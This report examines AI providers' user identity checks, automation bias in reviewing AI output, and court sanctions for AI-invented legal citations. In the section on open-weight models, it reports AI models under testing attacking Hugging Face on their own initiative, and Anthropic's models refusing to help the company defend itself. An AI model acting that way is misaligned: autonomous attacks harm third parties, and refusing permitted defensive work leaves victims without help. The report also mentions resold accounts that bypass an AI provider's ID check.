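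Anthropic's published rules concern location and business ties, not citizenship. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a 'new' Claude AI ban* (2026) explains that they exclude people in an unsupported country, companies registered there and those companies' employees abroad, and companies controlled from there. A Russian in New Zealand would be ineligible if they worked remotely for a Moscow firm but not if they worked for a local one, and checking their passport would not show which. Some Chinese passport holders lost their accounts and others kept them, which suggests that Anthropic was not banning every citizen of an unsupported country.

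Life.ru's *Claude закрывает двери* (2026) reports an industry estimate that fewer than 5% of the users in Russia whom Anthropic asked for documents passed the check. The estimate is weak evidence because it rests on industry contacts, social media posts and a poll of subscribers. It also covers only people living in Russia, whom the rules already exclude, so we can infer little from it about how Anthropic treats Russians elsewhere.

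Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says it excludes companies controlled from countries such as China because the law there can force them to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. That is a reason to check who owns a company, but it does little to justify excluding someone who has emigrated from one of those countries. If Anthropic excluded people by passport, it would be using an easy test instead of the one its rules call for.

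### What banks' checks suggest

Banks have had to identify their customers for decades, mainly to prevent money laundering, and the results are discouraging. *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (Pol, 2020) estimates that authorities recover about $3 billion a year out of roughly $3 trillion in criminal money, or 0.1%. Compliance costs businesses about $300 billion, a hundred times the amount recovered.

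All three figures are rough, because criminals do not report their income and estimates of compliance costs rely partly on surveys. Levi, Reuter and Halliday had already argued in *Can the AML system be evaluated without better data?* (2018) that the available data were too poor to evaluate the system properly. Pol's estimate also measures success only by the money recovered, so it leaves out any crime that the checks deterred and any case where a bank's records helped convict a trafficker who had already spent the money. On Pol's figures, the system would have to prevent about a tenth of all criminal income to cover its cost, which is possible but unproven.

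How well a check works also depends on who carries it out. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants and emailed thousands of requests to firms that set up companies for clients. International standards require such firms to identify their customers. In nearly half of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it did not ask for any. A few large AI providers that use the same specialist to check identity would probably be more consistent than thousands of small firms.

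Banks also show how checks can exclude honest people. A bank that fears a fine may close the accounts of a whole group, such as money-transfer firms or charities working in war zones, because examining each customer costs more than the business is worth. An AI provider has a similar incentive, because admitting the wrong person could cause a scandal or a breach of export controls, while turning away an honest subscriber costs it a monthly fee.

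### Breaches, missing documents and other models

Collecting identity documents puts users at risk if the documents are stolen. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that a breach at a customer-service contractor may have exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to appeal a decision about their age. Victims can't change their faces the way they can change a stolen password. Leaving the images with Persona keeps them off the AI companies' own systems, but OpenAI and Anthropic both use Persona, so a single breach there could affect customers of both.

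The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people lack official identification, most of them in poorer countries. Anthropic refuses temporary paper IDs, which may be all that a refugee or someone waiting for a new licence has. Others, such as dissidents or people asking about an abusive partner, have documents but good reasons not to hand them over. A compulsory check could make a chatbot unusable for them even if the provider never leaked anything.

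A dishonest user may rent someone else's identity. Robo Rhythms' *Anthropic Claude ID Verification Just Went Live* cites a *South China Morning Post* report that, within 48 hours of Anthropic introducing its check, sellers on Chinese forums were offering accounts that had already passed it. This evidence is secondhand and does not indicate how many accounts were sold. A rented account is still somewhat easier to trace than an anonymous one, because the police can question the person who passed the check, if that person is within their reach.

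Users can also switch to an open-weight model, which needs no account. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face on their own initiative. Forlini reports that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to respond, but they refused, so it turned to an open-source Chinese model. A company under attack needs help immediately, which is a good argument for approving defenders in advance. But an attacker whom Anthropic refuses can download the same model.

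Ordinary users appear to be switching too. Life.ru reports that Chinese models' share of requests on one Russian platform rose from 15.4% in May to 38% in November. Access restrictions may explain part of the rise, but some Chinese models are also cheaper.

Restricting the strongest models can still give defenders time to fix security flaws if the freely available models are less capable. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Cyber to find more than 400 flaws in a widely used operating system, each of which could give an intruder greater control. Defenders can repair such flaws while most attackers lack a comparable tool. This argument applies to hacking tools and perhaps a few other capabilities, but not to drafting letters, because open-weight models already do that well enough for almost any fraudster.

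### What governments require

China is the clearest example of a government requiring identity checks on AI users. Since January 2023, its rules on "deep synthesis", which cover software that generates text, images, audio or video, have required providers to verify users' real identities. Providers can do this with a mobile phone number, an ID number or the national online identity service, and they must not let unverified users publish through their services. The check is quick because people in China already have to show identification to get a phone number, but it also helps the state trace its critics.

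The EU's AI Act contains no general duty to identify users. OpenAI and Anthropic introduced the checks described here as company policy. Some governments do require age checks for particular content. In the United Kingdom, services that let people generate pornography with AI must use highly effective age checks. Australia has required age checks for some sexual and self-harm content from AI chatbots since March 2026. These laws put the duty on the provider, and adults who don't want to prove their age can still use a chatbot for other purposes.

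## Can people reliably check what an AI produces?

People can usually check an AI system's output when a quick look-up settles the matter, but they often miss errors that take expert judgement to find. In recent experiments, doctors and programmers accepted wrong output that they could have questioned. Better models make fewer errors, but readers may have more trouble finding the ones that remain.

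### Why readers miss errors

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. The bias leads to what *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls errors of commission and omission. If a lawyer asks an AI system to list the risky clauses in a contract, deleting a harmless clause because it was on the list is an error of commission, and overlooking a dangerous clause because it wasn't is an error of omission. A lawyer who reads the list carefully may notice that the harmless clause doesn't belong there, but the list gives no sign that a dangerous clause is missing.

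*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises work by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), which traced over-reliance on machines to how people divide limited attention more than to laziness. Someone with several things to do will attend less to the one that a machine seems to handle well, and a rule requiring vigilance can't increase the attention they have.

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted pictures of blood cells into cancerous and healthy ones. When 10% of the pictures showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those cells on average, even though they had been told the proportion in advance. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common. Taking the majority view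 of seven students made the result slightly worse, because each student was more likely to miss a cancerous cell than to catch it. An employer may therefore gain nothing by adding more reviewers. Experts would probably have missed fewer cells, but on many tasks the errors of good AI systems are also much rarer than 10% of outputs.

### Cheap and costly checks

A lawyer can confirm in a minute that a cited case exists, but has to read it to find out whether it supports the argument. A doctor checking a diagnosis may have to examine the patient again or order another test. A programmer can run a program to see whether it works, but it may pass every test and still fail in a situation nobody thought to test.

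*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to check. A general duty to check will therefore work worst for the outputs that most need expert attention. The duty may also cancel the benefit of using AI, because the only adequate way to check a difficult diagnosis may be to work it out again.

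### What happens when the advice is wrong

Even doctors who have studied AI can follow bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the doctors received the model's ordinary advice, while the other half received advice with errors that the researchers had planted for three of the six cases.

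The doctors with flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. These averages cover all six cases, only three of which had planted errors. If the groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the gap in correct first-choice diagnoses on the other three was about 29 percentage points. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

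Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology doctors answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer and its sources. The errors were the system's own, and it was wrong on roughly one question in eight. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When a doctor had been right and the system was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. The advice still helped the doctors overall, so a ban on consulting it would have led to more wrong answers.

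Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

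Real products are often wrong much less than 30% of the time, and one trial of a more accurate system was encouraging. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists read cases with and without AI help. The system showed them a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 cases, or about 2%. The researchers counted only 12 readings in which a pathologist replaced a correct diagnosis with the system's wrong one. That count leaves out cases the pathologist would have got wrong anyway, but it still suggests that specialists can resist the errors of a system that is usually right.

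Programmers did worse when nothing warned them of a problem. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with an AI agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it visibly failed, and sometimes it passed the automatic checks but had a hidden defect. Participants often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. They fixed 12 of 24 defects immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a failure makes people alert only briefly.

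### How often workers check

Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), the recent survey with the best sample, questioned 1,106 employed American adults in July 2026. They used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with only minor edits. However, this figure measures editing rather than checking. A worker may check a document thoroughly and find nothing to change, or rewrite its opening without checking any facts.

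In Resume Now's *AI Oversight Gap Report*, 35% of more than 1,000 employed American adults said they rarely or only occasionally reviewed AI output before using it. Resume Now sells help with CVs and is not a research institute, and some respondents may have exaggerated their diligence. The results were worse in a larger survey by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, which covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Desmarais (2025) reports that most employees in that survey admitted not fact-checking AI results before using them at work.

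Some of this neglect is reasonable. The 12 regular AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said they checked important work more closely, and checked less closely when they were in a hurry or the system had done well before. Checking less when little is at stake avoids wasting time. Relying on past success is riskier, because a user can learn from it how often a system fails but not which output will be wrong next.

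### The errors that remain

The best current models still make mistakes on simple tasks, and the mistakes are hard to predict. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but on average they answered all four variants correctly four times each in only 86% of the groups.

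When a test requires a model to succeed on every attempt, small error rates add up quickly. A model with a 99% chance of success on each of 16 independent attempts would get all 16 right only 85% of the time. Errors accumulate in the same way for someone who relies on AI output every day.

When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a group of four variants, it usually failed on only one and answered the other three correctly on every try. Someone who tests a model on one question therefore learns little about whether it will get a very similar one right. Asking the same question again helps only sometimes, because roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time. The rest came from questions it answered inconsistently.

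Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had failed, so these percentages are not error rates for everyday work. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the test is a better guide to performance in reading photographs than in drafting contracts.

People made mistakes too. On one question from each group, individuals were right 90.8% of the time, even though the researchers had removed questions that fewer than three of four people solved. If a person with that accuracy independently redid the work of a model that was right 97% of the time, about three-quarters of their disagreements would be due to the person's mistakes. But people and models tended to struggle with different subjects. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models nearly always got right, and did well on counting objects, where the models did poorly. A person who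 makes more mistakes than the model overall can therefore still be a useful checker, provided somebody investigates the disagreements instead of assuming the person is right.

### When better models make worse readers

Suppose a company's AI system produces 1,000 outputs a day, of which 20 (2%) are wrong. Its staff read every output and catch 70% of the errors, so 6 get through. The company then buys a better model that gets only 5 (0.5%) wrong. The staff are now less alert and catch 40% of the errors, so 3 get through. The table adds a third model, with an error rate between these two. All the figures are invented.

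| | 2% wrong | 1% wrong | 0.5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors a day | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Share that readers catch | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| Errors that get through | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Outputs read for each error caught | 71 | 250 | 500 |

The best model halves the number of errors that get through, even though the staff have become worse at finding them. Even if nobody read its outputs, it would let through five errors, fewer than the oldest model does when every output is read. Improving the model can therefore protect people more than requiring users to check it. But the staff's loss of attention can also cancel an improvement entirely, as it does with the 1% model.

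Catching each error also costs more as models improve. If reading an output costs $5, the company spends $5,000 a day whichever model it uses. That comes to about $357 for each error caught with the oldest model and $2,500 with the best one. With the best model, reading everything is worthwhile only if the average error caught would have cost more than $2,500. A duty to check every output therefore becomes harder to justify as models improve, except where an error could cause serious harm.

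A manager would also struggle to tell whether the readers were doing their job. The number of errors caught would fall from 14 a day to 2, but that could mean either that the model had improved or that the staff had stopped paying attention. A reader who approved one of the three remaining errors might look careless and take the blame Elish describes, despite doing no worse than most people would.

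### Do the remedies work?

General warnings about AI errors do little. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people respond to false AI answers. In one study, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they used its diagnostic advice. Telling people where a particular system tends to fail worked better across three kinds of task. For example, a provider might warn that its model often miscounts objects in photographs.

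The Pakistani doctors' results show that training is not enough by itself. But the trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped them without fully protecting them.

Forcing people to stop and think has produced mixed results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or tidying the minutes of a meeting. Three of the five contained a planted error. Before giving their verdict, some participants had to identify an assumption behind the AI's plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step failed, and some had to do both. A control group only clicked "Proceed".

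The people who looked for assumptions missed significantly fewer errors than those who considered a failed step, but no group did significantly better than the control group. Ghosh and colleagues call the question about assumptions the most effective, but their evidence is weak because, in a statistical model that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the question was associated with less accurate feedback than no question at all. They also cite an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which forcing people to reflect did reduce their reliance on wrong suggestions, although participants disliked the designs that worked best.

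Links to sources make answers easier to check, and Blanchard and colleagues found that they tend to reduce reliance on wrong answers. Explanations without sources can increase it, because they make an answer seem complete without making it easier to test. But sources can also mislead users. Chanda and colleagues studied cases where doctors had been right and the AI was wrong. Doctors kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the AI's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The researchers did not assign good and bad sources at random, so doctors who already found the AI's answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. Even so, opening the source was clearly not enough, because a user also has to judge whether it supports the claim, which can be as difficult as answering the original question.

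Another approach is to have the person decide before seeing the AI's answer. Everett, Bunning and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, using a system in which the clinician and the AI assessed a case separately and the AI then compared their conclusions. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that clinicians did better than with conventional resources whether the AI gave the first or the second opinion, but that working with a clinician did not automatically beat the AI alone. Medical Economics describes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies that reached a similar conclusion about teams of doctors and AI, and notes that people, especially experts, often override advice that is better than their own judgement. A duty to check can therefore add errors as well as remove them. However, most of these comparisons measure performance on a defined diagnostic task, and a doctor may know things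 about a real patient that nobody has told the system.

A second AI can check far more output than a person can. Suppose two models each get 20 of 1,000 outputs wrong and make the same mistake on 10 of them. They disagree on 20 outputs, so a person has only those to examine instead of all 1,000. Errors are no longer rare among them, since the first model is wrong on half. But nobody examines the 10 shared mistakes, so all 10 get through, compared with 6 in the earlier example, where people read everything.

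How well one model can check another's answers depends on how many mistakes they share. Kelly and colleagues found that different models often failed the same variant of a question. In one group of four variants, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one, while the other three caused few problems. A second model is still useful for catching errors, but agreement between two models does not prove that an answer is right.

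### Does human oversight excuse bad systems?

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, argues that many rules requiring human oversight do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 such policies and concluded that people cannot do what the policies ask, and that the policies make flawed systems seem acceptable. Suppose a welfare office wants to use software that flags people for fraud but is wrong too often to decide cases alone. Requiring an official to approve each decision may persuade the public that the system is safe. If the official approves nearly everything, almost the same people lose their benefits as if the software had decided alone, and the agency and the software's supplier can blame the official.

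Officials may also lack the time to do better. In *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025), Green says that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

Supporters of human oversight can reply that it is possible to design it well and test whether it works. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images for AI training. Of the images that needed labels, 20% showed cancerous cells. The researchers mixed in images with known answers and told people whether they had got those right. When half of the known images showed cancerous cells, instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the images that needed labels. An employer could similarly add known errors to the work staff review, which would keep staff alert and show how many errors they catch. Staff who expect more errors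 will also raise more false alarms, so the employer would have to count those too.

Researchers can also measure how much human effort a system needs, which a buyer may not be able to tell from its accuracy alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

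This reply to Green holds only if someone runs the tests. Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to justify using it, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and submit both to public review. The EU's AI Act requires less, because its oversight duty does not expressly oblige deployers to measure how many errors their overseers catch.

A hospital or a large law firm could plant errors in AI output to test whether its staff catch them. Sole practitioners can't easily test themselves this way because they would know where the errors were, and nobody will test a person who uses a chatbot at home. These users can realistically be required to confirm that a source exists or that a sum adds up. Requiring them to guarantee that the whole output is sound would mostly settle who is blamed when it is wrong.

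## What do professional rules demand, and have sanctions worked?

Professional rules require a lawyer who uses AI to confirm that every case in a brief exists and supports the argument. This is one of the most realistic duties to place on an AI user, yet courts have recorded more than 2,000 breaches by lawyers and by people representing themselves. The number of new breaches fell during 2026, probably more because AI models improved than because sanctions deterred people. Doctors have a similar duty but often have no comparable way to check what an AI system tells them.

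### The duty to check a citation

In American federal courts, the duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Anyone who presents a paper to the court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. The rule is much older than generative AI and covers both lawyers and people who represent themselves.

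Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, describes how strict the rule has been at different times. Until 1983 courts punished only bad faith, and rarely. Amendments that year required a reasonable inquiry and made sanctions compulsory, which critics said discouraged lawyers from trying new arguments. Since 1993 sanctions have been optional, and a judge may impose only what is needed to deter repetition. A party seeking sanctions must also give its opponent 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing. This safe harbour does not apply when the judge raises the problem, as judges usually have in AI cases.

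The best-known of those cases is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). An airline argued that an injured passenger had sued after a treaty's two-year time limit, and the passenger's lawyers replied by citing nine cases that ChatGPT had invented. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such decisions kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, notes that the lawyers blamed a limited research subscription. When the court asked for copies of the opinions, the lawyers submitted text that ChatGPT had also written.

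The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total, and made them write to their client and to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. The judge based the finding of bad faith on the lawyers' evasions after the court had questioned them. Their client also lost out. According to Rodriguez, the appeals court had never settled whether the time limit could be paused, so the lawyers had a real argument but failed to make it properly.

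Lawyers can be sanctioned even if they used a specialist tool. In a 2025 California case that Rodriguez describes, the court fined a lawyer who had relied on Lexis+ AI, a product of a well-known legal research company. Courts disagree about whether to sanction honest mistakes. When a judge considers sanctions without a request from the other side, the Second Circuit requires bad faith, while most other federal appeals courts ask only whether the lawyer acted reasonably. In 2024, a New York judge applying the Second Circuit's rule found at most "extreme carelessness" and imposed no sanction on a lawyer who had filed three invented cases, believing that a respected colleague had found them.

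Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, lawyers who use generative AI keep their ordinary duties, including competence, confidentiality, honesty towards the court and supervision of staff. The opinion is advisory, although state bars often follow such opinions. How much checking a lawyer must do under the opinion depends on "the GAI tool and the specific task", as quoted by Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. That is sensible for internal notes, but courts expect lawyers to check every citation in a filing.

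Some judges also require disclosure. In mid-2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that no generative AI had drafted their filing or that a person had checked any AI-drafted text. Other judges adopted similar rules with different wording, so a lawyer who works in several courts has to look up each judge's rule. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, considered requiring a certificate in all its cases but decided against it.

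A certificate adds little to what Rule 11 already requires. It may remind a hurried lawyer to check, and a false one makes bad faith easier to prove. But in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn expects that some lawyers will sign one and still cite invented cases.

In England, the leading ruling is the High Court's *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025). In *Ayinde*, a barrister cited five authorities that did not exist. Regan (2025), in *The insider*, notes that nobody has given an accepted explanation of where they came from. In *Al-Haroun*, a solicitor relied on research that his client had done with AI tools, and 18 of the 45 authorities were fictitious. The court said that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources before using it, and that the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers must take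 practical steps to make sure they do. It listed penalties ranging from a public reprimand to contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police. It referred the lawyers to their regulators but did not start contempt proceedings.

The English court and the American Bar Association both place part of the duty on managers, who can change how a whole office works. A firm can require a second person to open every cited case before filing, but this doesn't help a sole practitioner.

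### What sanctions lawyers have received

The table shows some of the heavier penalties. The American examples come from Rodriguez and Vaquill, and the European one comes from So (2026), *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use*.

| Decision | What the lawyer did | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| *People v. Crabill*, Colorado, 2023 | Found the error, kept quiet and blamed an intern | Suspension for a year and a day, with 90 days served |
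| *ByoPlanet v. Johansson*, Florida, 2025 | Misused AI in four related cases | $85,567.75 towards the other side's costs |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon, 2025–26 | Deleted fake cases but kept the claims they supported | $110,204.38 in penalties and costs |
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, Ninth Circuit, 2026 | Corrected a filing without admitting the use of AI | $2,500 each and six months' suspension from that court |
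| European Court of Human Rights, 2026 | Filed many errors that a brief check would have found | Two-year ban from representing applicants |

Most lawyers face much lighter consequences. Vaquill downloaded Charlotin's database in October 2026 and found 587 American entries involving a lawyer. Only 158 recorded a payment of more than $1, and the median of those payments was $3,000. A professional sanction appeared in 116 entries, and some entries recorded only a warning.

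How lawyers respond after someone finds their error seems to greatly affect the consequences they face. *After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026) reviewed 100 recent American cases and found that serious consequences were markedly less common when the lawyer had promptly admitted the problem. Lawyers who own up may also have made smaller mistakes, so honesty may not explain the whole difference. But the Ninth Circuit wrote in *Lnu* that it might have imposed lesser sanctions if the lawyers had disclosed their use of AI and apologised.

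This leniency is useful because a quick correction can prevent much of the harm. In a Georgia divorce case, the husband's lawyer drafted an order that relied on nonexistent cases. The trial judge signed it, and the wife had to appeal to have it overturned.

### Did sanctions work?

Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that the database held 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026. The number of new cases had fallen in each quarter of the year.

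| Period in 2026 | Cases | Cases per day |
|---|---|---|
| January–March | 462 | 5.1 |
| April–June | 435 | 4.8 |
| July–September | 376 | 4.1 |
| 1 October–23 November | 117 | 2.2 |

Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools. He also thinks the problem was never very large relative to the number of documents courts receive. In *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, Clio, which sells software to law firms, compared an earlier count of 955 American entries with about 40 million American cases filed since the start of 2023, or roughly one entry per 41,000 cases. Most of those cases may have involved no AI, so the risk for an AI-assisted brief must be higher.

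Rodriguez argues that sanctions under Rule 11 have failed to deter lawyers. His evidence is that cases kept multiplying after *Mata*, despite more than 40 sanctions in federal courts. An Indiana judge wrote in 2025 that earlier penalties "have evidently failed to act as a deterrent". Rodriguez wants courts to punish unreasonable mistakes without proof of bad faith, to make lawyers pay the other side's costs more often, and to remove the 21-day safe harbour for invented material.

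The rise is weaker evidence than it seems, because lawyers were also using AI much more. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms over the summer) used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Rodriguez's cases end in late 2025, so the rise he describes is compatible with the later fall Charlotin describes.

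Still, the threat of a fine is weak. Suppose a lawyer could save a hypothetical $600 worth of time by not reading the cited cases. With a median fine of $3,000, a lawyer who thought only about money would skip the reading unless the chance of being fined were above 20%. Bad publicity and lost clients may cost far more than the fine, so published rulings may deter more than small penalties do.

Fines also can't deter people who don't know they are taking a risk. Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, studied 114 American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025. In many, the lawyer had not understood that AI tools could be wrong. Of the 129 firms and public bodies involved, half were sole practitioners and 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers.

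That 90% doesn't prove that small firms are more careless, because most American law firms are small and Pfefferkorn counted firms, not lawyers or briefs. But sole practitioners often have no colleague to check their work and may not be able to afford a good research service. Cheaper checks may help them more than larger fines would. Free Law Project, the charity Hicks writes for, offers free tools that check citations against court records.

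### What the counts miss

Some of the apparent fall arises because Charlotin often learns of decisions weeks or months after they are made. Stanford CIS's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* gave a total of 712 decisions around the end of 2025. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the latest total leaves 944, so the count of pre-2026 decisions has since grown by about a third. If the count for the third quarter of 2026 grew by only 23%, it would match the first quarter's.

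The fall is probably still real, because the database is growing more slowly. It gained about 5.0 entries a day between mid-May and 10 October, counting decisions of any date, and about 3.4 a day from then until 23 November. Decisions can also come months after the briefs they concern, so an improvement in lawyers' habits takes time to appear.

The database leaves out errors that no court noticed or wrote about. If a lawyer withdraws a brief during the 21-day safe harbour, the judge may never hear of the problem. Opponents have an obvious reason to look for fake citations, and a California appeals court gave them another in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025). According to LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are*, the court imposed a sanction of about $10,000 over invented citations but refused to award the opponent legal fees, because the opponent should have caught the errors.

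Most of the people in the database aren't lawyers. By Vaquill's count, 885 of the 1,492 American entries involved people representing themselves. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally classifies 64 of 100 British entries the same way and only 18 as involving lawyers. A court can fine these people or dismiss their claims, but they have no licence to lose, and many use AI because they can't afford a lawyer.

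Subtler errors may be replacing invented cases. Advocate's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* explains that a real case cited for a claim it doesn't support will pass a citation check, and may survive a quick read if it concerns a related area of law. According to Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, the Fifth Circuit has observed that the problem is now often false quotations or misstatements of law. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but left the false legal claims in the brief.

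Charlotin does record such errors when a court identifies them, but a judge can spot a nonexistent case much faster than a misdescribed one. A fall in recorded cases could therefore mean that the remaining errors have become harder to find. These errors also take lawyers more work to prevent.

### Separating sanctions from better tools

The number of recorded cases is roughly the product of four things: the number of AI-assisted filings, the share of AI drafts that contain a fabrication, the share of those that lawyers file without catching it, and the share of the resulting errors that a court notices and writes about. Better models reduce the share of drafts with fabrications, while sanctions mainly reduce the share that lawyers fail to catch. If AI use doubled and the fabrication rate fell by three-quarters, the number of recorded cases would halve even if lawyers checked no more carefully.

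A researcher could measure the effect of sanctions by checking every citation in a random sample of filings from each quarter, whether or not a judge had complained. The researcher would also need to know which AI model each lawyer had used. The database rarely helps here, since 466 of the 587 entries for American lawyers list the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". Running the same legal questions through old and new models would show how much of any improvement came from the models.

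A researcher could also compare courts. Lawyers everywhere can buy the same models, but their risk of punishment varies by court. If errors per AI-assisted filing fell faster where judges had begun to impose heavy penalties, sanctions would probably be part of the reason. The researcher would have to allow for differences in local practice, such as the share of cases that small firms handle.

Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves gives a rough test of professional discipline, because both groups can use many of the same AI tools but only lawyers face discipline. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) gives American figures from Charlotin's database. Lawyers accounted for 208 of 524 entries in 2025 (40%) and 256 of 668 in 2026 up to late July (38%). If discipline had made lawyers much more careful, their share should have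 fallen further, unless their use of AI had grown faster than other people's. The figures fit Charlotin's explanation better than the view that sanctions caused most of the fall, but they don't rule out a smaller effect.

### Doctors who follow or reject AI advice

Under malpractice law, a doctor is liable if their care fell below what a reasonably competent doctor would have given and this failure injured the patient. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Price, Gerke and Cohen applied this test to AI advice and concluded that liability usually depended on whether the treatment was standard, not on whether the AI had recommended it.

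| AI recommends | Doctor follows the advice | Doctor rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Little risk of liability | Liable if unusual care injures the patient |
| Unusual care | Liable if that care injures the patient | Little risk if the doctor gives standard care, even if the AI was right |

A doctor's safest course is therefore to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. This protects patients from bad advice, but it discourages doctors from acting on unusual advice that is correct. This may change if consulting AI becomes part of standard care, because a doctor who ignored the AI could then be negligent.

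Jurors may not reason as the table suggests. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had 2,000 American adults read stories about a doctor's decision. Doctors who accepted AI advice to give standard care faced less blame than doctors who rejected it. But doctors who rejected advice to give unusual care, and gave standard care instead, were not similarly protected from blame.

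In a study published in 2025, Bernstein and colleagues asked mock jurors to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain haemorrhage. Nearly three-quarters sided with the patient if an AI system had spotted the haemorrhage, compared with half if the system had missed it too. A warning that the doctor overruled can thus become evidence against the doctor, even if the system raises many false alarms. Telling jurors how often it does so reduced the effect, which is another reason for providers to publish error rates.

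The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, issued guidance in 2024 that holds doctors responsible for how they use AI. Under the guidance, doctors should be ready to explain why they followed an AI's advice and should document their reasons if they depart from it. But doctors who can give a reason may still miss the AI's errors, as the Pakistani trial with planted mistakes showed.

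Since January 2025, California has required clinics and doctors' offices to label AI-written messages to patients about their health and to explain how to reach a person. Messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed need no label. A 2025 Texas law requires practitioners who use AI in diagnosis to tell their patients and to review the records the AI creates. California's exemption gives clinics a reason to check messages. Patients may find the Texas disclosure hard to use, since few could judge whether the system was suitable.

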